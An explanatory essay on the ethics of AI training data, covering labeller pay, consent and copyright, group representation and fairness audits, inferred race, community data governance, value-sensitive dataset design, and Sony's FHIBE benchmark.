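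The repair made later downloads safer, but it could not change existing copies of LAION-5B or the image generators already trained on it, such as early versions of Stable Diffusion. LAION removed links to suspected abuse but did not ask the people in the remaining images for their consent.

Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, in 2019, but Kenny Peng and colleagues later found that researchers were still using copies of it and datasets derived from it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew its 80 Million Tiny Images dataset in 2020, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found racist and sexist slurs among the labels. The institute didn't try to fix the dataset, because the images were too small and too numerous to check by eye.

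### The people who label

In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. They worked for a contractor, Sama, and their labels helped OpenAI build a filter for such text. OpenAI paid Sama a contract rate of $12.50 an hour, which also had to cover Sama's other costs.

Data workers in richer countries can also be poorly paid. In 2025 the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and TechEquity, a campaign group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter of the workers relied on public assistance. Many also spent hours at their computers waiting for tasks, usually without pay. Someone who works 29 hours at $15 and waits another eight unpaid earns $11.76 an hour overall. Both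 organisations campaign on the issue and may have reached more dissatisfied workers than a random sample would, so the survey is better evidence that such conditions exist than of how common they are.

In the same year, *The Guardian* interviewed people who rated answers from Google's AI products through a contractor, GlobalLogic. Pay started at $16 an hour. Some workers said the time allowed for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15 or less, and one had to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer without being an expert. This is a bad way to treat workers, and it also produces bad labels, because a rater who has no time to check an answer will tend to reward one that sounds right.

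The pay may still be unfair even if, as employers can argue, these workers chose the job over the alternatives. Their choice is a reason to improve such jobs rather than abolish them. But a person can freely accept a task without knowing how disturbing it will be, or be unable to stop without losing the income. Mathewson and Pilarski (2022), in *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning*, ask designers to compare what they pay with a living wage where the work takes place. Better pay is possible, at least on a research budget. Longpre and colleagues paid the people who labelled websites for their audit $25 to $30 an hour.

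### Can a model be capable if its developers need permission?

In evidence published in January 2024, OpenAI told a committee of the British House of Lords that training the leading models without copyrighted material would be impossible. This does not imply that developers must use work without permission, because copyrighted material includes most openly licensed work, which its owners have already given permission to use.

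*The Common Pile* tested how well a model can perform when trained on text used with such permission. Its developers gathered eight terabytes of text from 30 kinds of source, including research papers, patents, computer code and old books. They then trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The one-trillion-token version beat models of the same size and training length on more than half of the benchmarks, and the two-trillion-token version was competitive with Llama 2. The models used in these comparisons dated from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than Comma on most tests.

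A smaller experiment gives a cleaner comparison, because only the data changed. The developers trained identical models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. FineWeb, which consists of ordinary web pages, gave the best results on most benchmarks. The openly licensed text gave the best results on two tests of academic and scientific knowledge, but did much worse on everyday common sense, possibly because people rarely put an open licence on things like blogs about their hobbies.

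Quantity is the larger problem. After cleaning, less than a quarter of the eight terabytes remained, and Comma's developers had to repeat many sources six times to reach one trillion tokens. To reach two trillion, they trained on some sources up to 16 times. Developers have less to draw on in other languages. *The German Commons*, for example, contains 154 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of the number used to train Apertus. The supply is growing, though, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

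Apertus avoided the shortage by including web pages unless their owners had opted out, instead of requiring open licences. It trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The table shows Hernández-Cano and colleagues' results, in per cent, for models before any training as chatbots. MMLU tests academic and professional knowledge, XCOPA tests common sense in several languages, and INCLUDE tests regional knowledge in 44 languages.

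| Model | MMLU | XCOPA | INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 61.6 | 66.5 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 | 61.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.9 | 61.7 | 53.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 65.2 | 69.8 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9 | 66.7 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.3 | 68.2 | 69.7 |

The small Apertus model is nearly level with Llama on MMLU and ahead of both Llama and Qwen on the multilingual tests. The large one is 11 points behind Llama and 18 behind Qwen on MMLU. The same opt-out rules applied to the training data for both sizes, so they are unlikely to explain the large model's whole gap. About 40 per cent of the training text was also in languages other than English, and the large Apertus improved on the small one by less than larger models usually do.

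Dongyang Fan and colleagues, some of whom worked on Apertus, tested the effect of opt-outs by training small models with and without text from sites that refused. Removing that text made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge but reduced their performance in specialised fields such as medicine, where a few publishers hold much of the best material.

Apertus was still far behind the leading models of September 2025. The chatbot version of its larger model scored 69.6 per cent on MMLU. In March 2023, OpenAI had reported 70.0 for GPT-3.5 and 86.4 for GPT-4, though with a somewhat different test procedure. Together these results refute the claim that useful models can't be built while respecting permission. They don't show that a leading developer would lose little by respecting it, because nobody in these experiments trained a model on that scale. Neither project attempted informed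 opt-in, so the results provide no evidence about it.

### The case for learning without permission

Many developers think that a model needs no more permission to learn from a public page than a person does. A student can read free websites, learn facts and a way of writing from them, and later earn a living from what they learned without owing the websites anything. Facts, ideas and styles belong to nobody, because otherwise the first person to write about a subject could control what others say about it. If a model learns general patterns from millions of pages and reproduces none of them, it has taken nothing an author owned. Requiring permission would let owners restrict the use of common knowledge and would favour companies rich enough to buy licences. Longpre and colleagues share part of this worry, since rules aimed at commercial AI also shut out archives and academic researchers.

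This is a good argument about facts and general patterns, provided the model doesn't recite its sources. Training methods like the one Apertus used can make recitation less likely. The argument is weaker on competition, because a student who becomes a writer competes with a few others, whereas a model can answer in place of all its sources at once. In a Pew Research Center study that Chowdhury cites, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15 per cent when it didn't. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, but publishers have reason to worry about it.

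The comparison with a student also doesn't justify ignoring an explicit refusal. People use it to argue that developers needn't ask everyone in advance, and the main practical reason is that asking everyone is impossible. But developers can easily read a refusal that an owner has already published, and honouring such refusals removed less than a tenth of Apertus's English text.

The argument applies least to people who appear in the data. Nobody owns the fact of the classmate's illness, but the objection to using it does not depend on ownership. A developer could reasonably train on the school newspaper's match reports unless the school had refused, but should leave out the article about the classmate's eating disorder unless the classmate agrees.

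## Who should be in the data, and when does inclusion do harm?

Leaving one article out of a training set protects the classmate and barely affects the model, but a model trained without data on most members of a group will make more mistakes about them.

Training usually minimises the average loss over everyone in the data. If p_g is group g's share of the records and L_g(f) is the average loss of model f on that group, training looks for the f that makes this sum smallest:

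L(f) = Σ p_g · L_g(f)

A group with a tenth of the records gets a tenth of the weight in training. Suppose a hospital predicts how many days patients need to recover from an operation. One group needs 10 days and another needs 20, and none of the features distinguishes them. If nine in ten records come from the first group, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 11 days, which is wrong by one day for the first group and nine days for the second. Collecting ten times as many records in the same proportions would not change the prediction. Collecting equal numbers from each group would move it to 15 days, which is wrong by five days for everybody.

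If the features do distinguish the groups, a flexible model can learn 10 days for one and 20 for the other. The small group's problem is then a shortage of examples. With 9,000 records from one group and 1,000 from the other, the random error in the small group's estimate is about three times as large as in the large group's. More records would reduce that error even if the proportions stayed the same. A team that finds a high error rate for one group should therefore check whether the model lacks examples or lacks a feature that distinguishes the group before recruiting more people from it.

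### Faces

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software that classified faces as male or female. According to the summary in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the software was almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but misclassified more than 30 per cent of darker-skinned women.

The usual tests would have hidden these gaps. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of IJB-A and 86.2 per cent of Adience, two standard sets of test faces. A classifier that failed on 1 per cent of lighter faces and 20 per cent of darker ones would still score about 96 per cent on Adience. After the results came out, the vendors updated their software and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women.

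The closest current evidence comes from a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms for this and reports two kinds of error by age, sex and region of birth or race. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the first kind, failing to match two photographs of one person, depends strongly on image quality. Poor lighting can cause these failures for dark-skinned people, and a camera that nobody adjusts can cause them for very tall or short people. The second kind, matching photographs of two different people, varies by group even when the photographs are good, and NIST names underrepresentation in the training images as one possible cause.

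Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that in July 2022, the worst-served group's false-match rate was from about 6 to more than 300 times the typical rate across groups (the geometric mean), depending on the algorithm. If the typical rate were 3 in 100,000, a ratio of 300 would mean about one false match in every 110 comparisons. Nearly all the ratios for failures to match were below 2. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the gaps remained in September 2026, although different algorithms had taken the lead.

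FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by March 2026. After a false match, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant. More varied training data might have prevented the false match, but even without it, an officer could have avoided the arrest by watching the footage.

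*Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) finds that darker skin tones remain strongly underrepresented even in datasets built to evaluate fairness. It presents 42,313 images of 3,564 people, graded on a ten-point scale of skin tone. Software is probably not a good substitute for human graders. In *TrueSkin* (2025), most of the large models that process both images and text chose the correct skin tone from six options only 40 to 50 per cent of the time, and they were biased towards lighter tones.

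### Photographs from poorer homes

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries et al., 2019) tested six object-recognition systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, each with the household's income. Accuracy was about 10 per cent lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those above $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States.

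Some objects, such as dish soap, look different in poorer homes. Others, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom, appear in unfamiliar places. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) compared the images in more detail and found, for example, that floors differed most in texture and pattern, and kitchen sinks in shape.

More photographs from poor homes would help with floors and sinks, but some errors come from the categories. Dollar Street files a straw mat under "bed" if a family sleeps on it, so a model that answers "mat" is marked wrong even though it has recognised the object. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) therefore adds the object's ordinary name ("straw mat") and its function ("object used for sleeping") to each photograph.

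Better models have not removed the accuracy gap between rich and poor households. *STAMP* (2026) compared image classifiers on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs and found that better classifiers improved by roughly the same proportion for all households, which meant larger absolute gains for richer ones. For example, if accuracy rises by a quarter for everyone, from 40 to 50 per cent in poor homes and from 60 to 75 per cent in rich ones, the gap grows from 20 points to 25. The test may understate the problem, because it covered only incomes from $210 to $1,841 a month, while the full collection runs from about $27 to $19,671. It is also weak evidence about the leading chatbots of 2026, which learn from far more images than an ordinary classifier does.

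### When records cover the poor too well

Government records often have the opposite imbalance. An American county can usually see the medical claims of families on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, but not those of families with private insurance. If a privately insured parent is treated for depression, the county's file shows zero treatments, as it would for a parent who had none.

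*The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studies how under-reporting affects a model when the rate of under-reporting differs between groups. It assumes that the outcome is a linear function of the true features Z, Y = α + βZ. The records contain X, which equals Z where the value was recorded and 0 where it wasn't, and they don't mark which zeros are missing values.

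Take the case of one feature, the number of treatments, with the same distribution in both groups. The weight that the model learns is then

β̂ = β · Var(Z) / (Var(Z) + (1 − m) · E[Z]²)

where m is the share of values that reach the file. Suppose each treatment truly adds 3 points to a family's risk and parents average 2 treatments, with a standard deviation of 2. Half the families are on Medicaid and have complete files, and the other half are privately insured and have none. The formula gives a weight of 2 instead of 3. To keep the average right, the model adds 4 points to everyone.

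| Family | Treatments | In the file | True risk | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Private insurance | 4 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Medicaid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Private insurance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the county contacts every family that scores 10 or more, it will contact only families on Medicaid, although families not on Medicaid are equally at risk.

When a model uses several features, it shifts weight from the incomplete one to others that correlate with it. Akpinar and colleagues prove that if all the true weights and correlations are positive, the group with more gaps in its records will always be selected too rarely when the threshold is high. But some features are negatively correlated. Visits to a paediatrician and visits to a doctor for adults both indicate poor health, for example, but few people make both. If such correlations are strong enough, the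 group with more gaps can be selected too often, though this seems to be uncommon in practice.

The researchers then deleted values from real datasets. In California census data, deleting some people's education or working hours lowered their group's share of the highest predicted incomes. In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, deleting one group's past convictions made the model flag that group less often and everyone else more often.

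Their most realistic test used a county's records of newborns to imitate Hello Baby, a programme in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts which children the authorities will remove from their families within three years. When the researchers set the mental and behavioural health records of families outside Medicaid to zero, the model selected families on Medicaid about 10 per cent more often. The real effect may be larger, because the original records probably had gaps. Hello Baby offers voluntary help, so selection may benefit a family, but the same distortion would do more harm in a model that chose which parents to investigate.

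The standard repairs worked badly. Deleting the health features reversed the disparity between insurance groups and sharply increased the selection of Black families when the programme was small. Replacing every zero with a plausible guess added convictions to the records of defendants who had none. Training only on rows without zeros recovered the correct weights but made the disparity worse, because the model still received incomplete files when it made predictions.

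Akpinar and colleagues propose two corrections. During training, they replace the ordinary loss with

(1/m) · loss on the recorded value − ((1 − m)/m) · loss with the value set to 0

which, averaged over the values that happen to go missing, equals the loss on the true value. When the model makes a prediction, they replace a recorded zero with the average true value among people whose files show zero. In the COMPAS test, using separate corrections for each group, this reduced the disparity considerably with no visible loss of accuracy. But the test used artificial gaps that fell at random within each group, and the method needs a good estimate of m.

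It also can't supply information the county never had. In the example above, it could at best assume 2 treatments for each privately insured family and give them all 6 points. None would reach the threshold, including those most in need of help. The county could buy private insurers' claims to complete the files, but then it would be monitoring everyone's health.

### Collecting race to check for racism

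A similar conflict arises when a team wants to check a model for unequal errors, because it can't compare error rates by race without knowing people's race. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local records often left it out. According to *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022), these gaps largely hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were until the data improved.

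The paper also describes how such data can hurt the people in it, most directly by exposing them. Far fewer Grindr users disclosed their HIV status after learning that the dating app had shared it with analytics firms. Data can also expose people who shared nothing. US immigration authorities bought phone-location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants, and a pattern learned from some of them can help the authorities find others.

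Categories can misdescribe people too. A form that offers only two genders gives some people no accurate answer. When Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders share a single box, a prosperous average can hide a disadvantaged group among them. Whoever holds the data also usually decides what counts as fair. Insurers, for instance, have used group statistics to defend charging some people more, arguing that each person should pay for their own risk.

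Andrus and Villeneuve compare three ways to obtain demographic data. People can report their own, someone can label them from a photograph or a text, or software can infer the category from other records. Self-reporting is probably the most accurate, and people at least know that the data exists, but many won't answer. Labelling and inference cover more people, but they produce more errors and the people being categorized have no say.

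There is good reason to ask people their race, except when the data are meant to capture how others perceive them. A landlord who turns away applicants because of how they look is reacting to perceived race, which may differ from the race the applicants would report. Auditors of that landlord should record the race a stranger would assume, and disclose that they did so.

### What inferred race does to an audit

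Companies often choose inference because it is cheap, and because federal rules generally bar American lenders from asking about race except for mortgages. The common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a surname with an address:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) · P(place | race)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White. If someone with that surname lives in an area that is home to twice as large a share of the country's Black population as of its White population, the method estimates a two-thirds chance that the person is Black. If the same person moves to an area where the ratio is reversed, the chance drops to one-third and the label changes to White.

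Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version of the race proxy that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Of the people it labelled Black, 73.9 per cent had described themselves as Black, but the paper's counts imply that it correctly labelled only 65 per cent of Black voters and labelled 32 per cent of them White.

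Xin and colleagues matched each voter to the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postal area. They then compared each group's premiums with those of White voters. The table gives the extra monthly cost in dollars.

| Group | Self-reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
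| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

The middle column shows how putting people in the wrong group shrinks the gap, because each group's average becomes a mixture. White voters paid least and were the majority, so those mislabelled as Black pulled the Black group's average down. Black voters mislabelled as White pushed the comparison group's average up.

The last column shows the gap that an auditor using inferred race would report. For Black voters it is 29 per cent too large, because both premiums and errors in inferred race vary by area. White people are more likely to be labelled "Black" if they live in mostly Black areas, and Black people are more likely to be labelled "White" in mostly White areas, so the comparison by race becomes partly a comparison by neighbourhood. After adjusting for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was still too large,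 at $2.27 instead of $1.74.

Every premium in this study depended only on place, age and sex, so geography may distort the result more than it would distort an audit of individual prices. But the result still shows that an auditor can't assume inferred race understates a disparity, and that an insurer could pass or fail an audit because of the inferred labels.

### Measuring with less personal data

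An audit doesn't always need data on each person's race. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide from the American non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, begins with the question of whether a team is studying real people or representations of them. A company can test CV-scanning software on fictional applicants whose names are common in different communities, before any real applicant is involved. It can also test an image-cropping tool on photographs labelled by apparent skin tone.

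For real people, the guide's options include asking them, linking to a dataset that already has the answer, and comparing places. An insurer in North Carolina could compare premiums in mostly Black and mostly White areas without guessing anyone's race. This would show how premiums differ between areas, a narrower question than how they differ between Black and White customers. Interviews can reveal problems that the dataset doesn't record.

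Bogen recommends that teams plan the collection with the communities concerned, avoid storing sensitive traits in a form easily linked to a person, and keep perceived traits separate from actual ones. Teams should also combine safeguards. For example, a separate unit might hold the demographic data, release only totals, and delete the underlying data after the audit. Encryption can also let two organisations compare their records without revealing them to each other.

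These safeguards protect better against leaks than against misuse. As Andrus and Villeneuve point out, anonymous data can still put people in categories they reject or support a definition of fairness they had no part in choosing. Some anonymisation methods also distort results by adding noise or merging categories.

### Communities that govern their own data

Andrus and Villeneuve favour arrangements in which the people in the data share control of it. In a data cooperative, members pool their records and decide together how to use them, while in a data trust, an independent trustee decides on their behalf. Both let a group refuse the use of its data. Individual consent does this poorly because a model can learn about the whole group from the few members who agree.

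Refusing to be included in training data makes most sense when the system itself is the threat. A group that police already watch closely has little to gain from face recognition that identifies its members more reliably. Adding their faces to the data would reduce false matches, but it would also make the surveillance more effective.

Indigenous peoples have developed this idea furthest. Andrus and Villeneuve describe tribes that ran their own data collection and rejected "blood quantum", an outside standard that defines membership by ancestry. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). They were a response to FAIR, an earlier set of principles under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR concerns how easily others can use a dataset, and CARE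 adds who may decide on that use and who benefits from it.

In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, invited speakers of te reo Māori to read sentences aloud. In ten days, about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech, which Te Hiku used to build its own speech recognition. Under the licence for the recordings, the broadcaster is their guardian rather than their owner, and outside projects can use them only if they benefit Māori. Speakers got the technology without their recordings going to large technology companies, and their trust in the broadcaster probably helped it collect so much so quickly.

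Te Hiku could refuse to hand over its own archive, but it had no control over recordings that others had put online. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser it released in 2022, on audio collected from across the web, including more than a thousand hours labelled as Māori.

Collective control also raises the question of who speaks for the group. A member may want a commercial product to work in their language now, whatever the elders decide. A group that keeps its members out of every dataset makes it harder to prove that a hospital or a bank treats them badly. These objections are weaker where a community already has institutions that its members accept, as many Indigenous peoples do.

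Families on Medicaid have no such institution. They also can't keep their claims out of government files without giving up the insurance. A county could still give them a say in whether it uses those claims to offer help, to investigate parents, or not at all.

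## What steps does a value-sensitive collection follow, and do they work?

A county that wants families on Medicaid to have a say in how it uses their claims data has to ask them while their answers can still change what it collects. Andrews and colleagues observe that documentation, audits and bias tests usually begin once the data exists, and that late fixes can't undo a breach of privacy. Their recommendations cover purpose, consent and diversity, and start before collection. Although written for photographs used to test vision models for fairness, most of them suit any data about people.

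*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) adds questions for a dataset's creators to answer at each stage, from motivation to maintenance. IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, adds a procedure for turning stakeholders' values into requirements that engineers can test. Together with the three investigations of value sensitive design, these sources suggest nine steps. The last column of the table shows what changes when the data will train a generative model.

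| Step | Product | With a generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Statement of intended and prohibited uses | Users will find purposes nobody listed, so the limits also belong in the model's terms of use |
| Stakeholders | Map of who is affected and who speaks for them | Includes everyone who wrote a document or appears in one |
| Value tensions | Record of each conflict and how the team settled it | Adds authors' claims to credit and payment |
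| Target | Statement of what the label should capture, and why this label | Covers the mix of documents, the filters and the instructions to raters |
| Pilot | Trial results and the changes they led to | The team trains a small model and reads its output |
| Collection | Data, with records of consent and pay | Asking everyone is rarely possible, so the team checks for refusals |
| Documentation | Datasheet | Also reports what each filter removed |
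| Outside review | Written findings, and a decision to continue, change or stop | Reviewers also try to make the model recite private text |
| Maintenance | Contact, update schedule and withdrawal route | Withdrawal usually reaches only the next model |

### A hardship grant, from purpose to target

Suppose a city gives one-off grants of $1,500 to households that can't afford essentials. It receives 4,000 applications a year and has money for 1,000 grants. Caseworkers need ten weeks to read the applications, so the city wants a tool that ranks applicants by need.

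The purpose statement says that the tool will order the queue and that a caseworker will decide every case. It prohibits anyone from using the data to refuse applicants automatically, look for fraud, or inform landlords or immigration officers. It also commits the city to using a short published points rule instead if the model is no better at finding needy households. Andrews and colleagues want such a statement before collection because people who write documentation afterwards can adjust their account to fit whatever data they ended up with. An early statement also makes it easier to notice when data gathered for one purpose starts being used for another.

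A vague statement does little of this. The scorecard in *AI Data Development* (2025) gives a dataset one point for a clear purpose, zero for a vague one and minus one for a missing one, so "to support residents" would earn no points. Nobody can list every use that should be prohibited, so the template in *Data Cards* (2022) covers only *known* unsuitable uses. The city could start with those that someone has already proposed, such as a request from its own fraud department.

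The next step is to map the stakeholders. Caseworkers are direct stakeholders because they will use the scores. The indirect stakeholders are the applicants, their partners and children, past applicants whose files might enter the data, and people who need help but never apply. A tenants' adviser or a disability group can speak for some of them, and a food bank may know the people who don't apply. Andrews and colleagues recommend treating vulnerability as a matter of degree and circumstance. An applicant whose rent is due on Friday can't easily refuse a request from the city, but the same person might be able to a year later.

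That creates the first value tension. A consent box on the application form is cheap and reaches everyone, but applicants may think that leaving it blank will cost them the grant. The team decides to have someone with no role in the grant decision ask for consent separately, and to tell applicants that caseworkers won't see their answer. The second tension is that medical letters would help the city find people with high health costs but would also reveal their illnesses. The team decides to use a monthly cost figure instead, which a caseworker checks against receipts without keeping copies. The record also notes who disagreed. For instance, the disability group wanted the city to keep the proof so that people wouldn't have to provide it twice.

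Under IEEE 7000, the city would turn these settlements into requirements an engineer can test, such as "the database stores no medical receipts" rather than "respect privacy". It would keep them in a register that links each requirement to the value behind it. Teams using the standard also look for values by considering a system's consequences, its effects on people's character, and their duties. This supplies some of the ethical theory that Jacobs and Huldtgren found missing from value sensitive design, though the standard doesn't specify which value should take priority when values conflict.

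The target statement comes fourth. The city wants to know how many of ten essentials, such as food, heating and medicine, a household would go without over the next month if it got no grant. The team considers three labels that are already in its files and rejects them all:

- Income leaves out debts, illness and the number of people who live on it.
- Past awards would teach the model to copy earlier caseworkers.
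- Rent arrears after the decision depend partly on who received a grant.

The city chooses a new label, the number of essentials the household lacked in the month before it applied. An interviewer records this number before anyone decides the case, so the grant can't have affected it. The city acknowledges in its statement that someone who lost a job last week may have lacked nothing last month, in which case the model will rank that person too low. It therefore sends anyone who has just lost their income straight to a caseworker.

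If the city also wanted a chatbot to help people write their applications, the team would at first have no label to choose. They would have to specify in the statement whose letters the model should learn from. Training on successful letters would teach the model what impressed past caseworkers, and the team would have to decide whether a good letter wins a grant or describes the household accurately.

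### From the pilot to a withdrawal

For the pilot, the team picks 200 applicants at random and sends two interviewers to each household on different days. Suppose the interviewers agree about food and medicine but often disagree about heating, because some households say they have heating when they own a heater they can't afford to run. The team rewrites the question. It also applies the validation tests for a proxy and compares ways of choosing 50 of the 200 households:

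| How the city chooses 50 households | Essentials they lack, on average |
|---|---|
| Lowest income | 3.4 |
| Points rule | 4.1 |
| Trial model, on households left out of its training | 4.6 |
| Interview results themselves | 5.5 |

The model meets the condition in the purpose statement, but it beats the points rule by only half an essential per household. The team has to decide whether that gain justifies giving up a rule that applicants can read and dispute. This example assumes the team goes ahead.

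It then interviews 1,200 more applicants, again chosen at random, so that the data includes people whom caseworkers would normally refuse. Each interview costs $60, of which the household receives $25. The total of $72,000 would have paid for 48 grants.

Andrews and colleagues recommend that people at this stage describe themselves, on a form that lets them choose more than one category and add an answer in their own words, without labelling that option "other". They also recommend that pay exceed the local minimum wage and reflect how hard the task is, and that dataset creators record who labelled the data. In the city's project, the interviewers do the labelling. If some of them record fewer missed meals than others do in similar households, the city can find out only if it knows who conducted each interview.

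The seventh product is the datasheet, named after the document that electronics manufacturers supply with every component to describe how it behaves and what it suits. Gebru and colleagues provide questions for it, including what information is missing, who collected the data and for what pay, and how people consented and can withdraw consent. They want creators to read all the questions before collecting data, then answer each set at the relevant stage. The city's datasheet would report that people who gave up on the online form are missing, reproduce the consent wording, and explain the change to the heating question. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet can't prove that data measure the intended concept, though it may contain enough information to show that they don't.

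An ordinary research ethics board may not be enough for the outside review. Andrews and colleagues note that American rules often exempt data that is already public, and that boards can't consider effects on society beyond the study. The city appoints a panel of two past applicants, one of whom it had refused, along with a statistician and a benefits adviser. The panel reads the purpose and target statements before the pilot, and the test results before launch. For academic datasets, Andrews and colleagues propose that conferences accept proposals before collection begins, as more than 300 journals do with studies called registered reports. Researchers could then choose a slower, more careful method without the risk that nobody will publish the result.

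Maintenance continues for as long as the city uses the tool. Rents and fuel prices change, so the city interviews 100 new applicants each year and compares their answers with the model's predictions. Applicants can withdraw their data by telephone as well as by web form, because some have no internet access. A ranking model based on 1,400 interviews takes minutes to train, so the city can delete a person's record and retrain the model the same week, which the developer of a large language model can't do.

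### A real case: Sony's FHIBE

Sony AI used many of these practices to build the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a dataset for testing whether vision models work equally well for different people. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE's 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Users may not train models on the dataset, except tools that detect or reduce bias. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists other prohibited uses, including law enforcement, emotion recognition, and guessing a person's race or religion.

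Sony hired companies to recruit participants, and began with a pilot. It assessed ten companies, gave six of them a small trial, and chose four. The released images came from three of those four.

Participants had to be adults. Before signing a consent form, they learned what they would earn, that Sony would publish their photographs and details, and that strangers might misuse the images, for example in deepfakes. Sony told the recruiters not to pay for referrals or help anyone through the sign-up, so that nobody would feel rushed. An independent ethics board approved the study.

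A participant can withdraw at any time and keep the money. Sony promises to respond within 30 days, remove the images, replace them if possible, and email all registered users asking them to delete the old version. It keeps a list of who has downloaded the data but doesn't monitor what they do with it, so deletion depends on their cooperation. Participants also agree that withdrawing won't affect technology others have already derived from their data.

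Participants reported most of their own details, including age, ancestry and skin tone. Sony asked for pronouns instead of gender identity because people are more likely to share them publicly, and for ancestry instead of race because racial categories differ between countries. It also asked about disability and pregnancy, but made these questions optional and published the answers only as totals.

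### What FHIBE found, and what it cost

Sony's researchers used these details to look for the causes of errors. Three face-verification models, which decide whether two photographs show the same person, were less accurate for people who use "she". The researchers traced the gap to greater variation in these people's hairstyles. A developer who knows this could make the model less sensitive to hairstyle, when they might otherwise have collected more photographs of women.

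FHIBE also helped explain why its results contradicted those from FACET, an earlier dataset. Software for detecting people did better on darker skin in FHIBE but on lighter skin in FACET. One widely used detector showed no significant difference by skin tone among images that showed most of the body. Much of the apparent skin-tone effect probably came from how much of each person the camera captured.

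Two general-purpose models showed stereotypes. When CLIP was asked to label people's gender, it gave a neutral label with a probability of 0.69 to people who use "he" and 0.38 to people who use "she", as if men were the default. BLIP-2, which answers questions about images, sometimes replied "drug dealer" or "prostitute" when asked about a person's occupation. When asked what crime someone had committed, it gave offensive answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry. These results show the kinds of bias the dataset can detect, but they are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026 because CLIP dates from 2021 and BLIP-2 from 2023.

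The recruiters delivered 28,703 images, which cost about $308,500, or $10.75 each. The cost per image in the released dataset was about $30, or $74 including another $450,000 for quality checks, legal work and a data platform. These figures exclude the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project, at least part-time, over two to three years.

Xiang and colleagues dropped 6,868 images for poor quality and 5,855 because of problems with consent or copyright forms. They removed another 3,848 because they suspected that the sender wasn't the person in the photograph. They then searched the web for 400 people chosen at random from those who remained, and found images of 14. At that rate, a similar search would find images of about 55 of the people they didn't check. A match doesn't prove fraud, since people put their own photographs online.

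Sony's high pay, though well intended, may have made fraud more tempting. The median participant earned 12 times the local minimum wage, and recruiters paid more for groups that were hard to find, such as older people. The suspicious images were more likely to show older people and people with lighter skin. A project with high pay therefore needs a budget for checking identities, but the risk of fraud doesn't justify paying people badly.

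FHIBE's diversity has limits too. Africa accounts for 44.7 per cent of the images and Europe for 4.4 per cent, the reverse of the usual imbalance, but only 0.3 per cent come from low-income countries. Participants had to pass a short English test. Sony excluded residents of mainland China, countries under sanctions, and four American states (California, Illinois, Texas and Washington). Sorting people by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups. Half of these groups have nine images or fewer each, too few to measure a model's error rate for the group with any precision.

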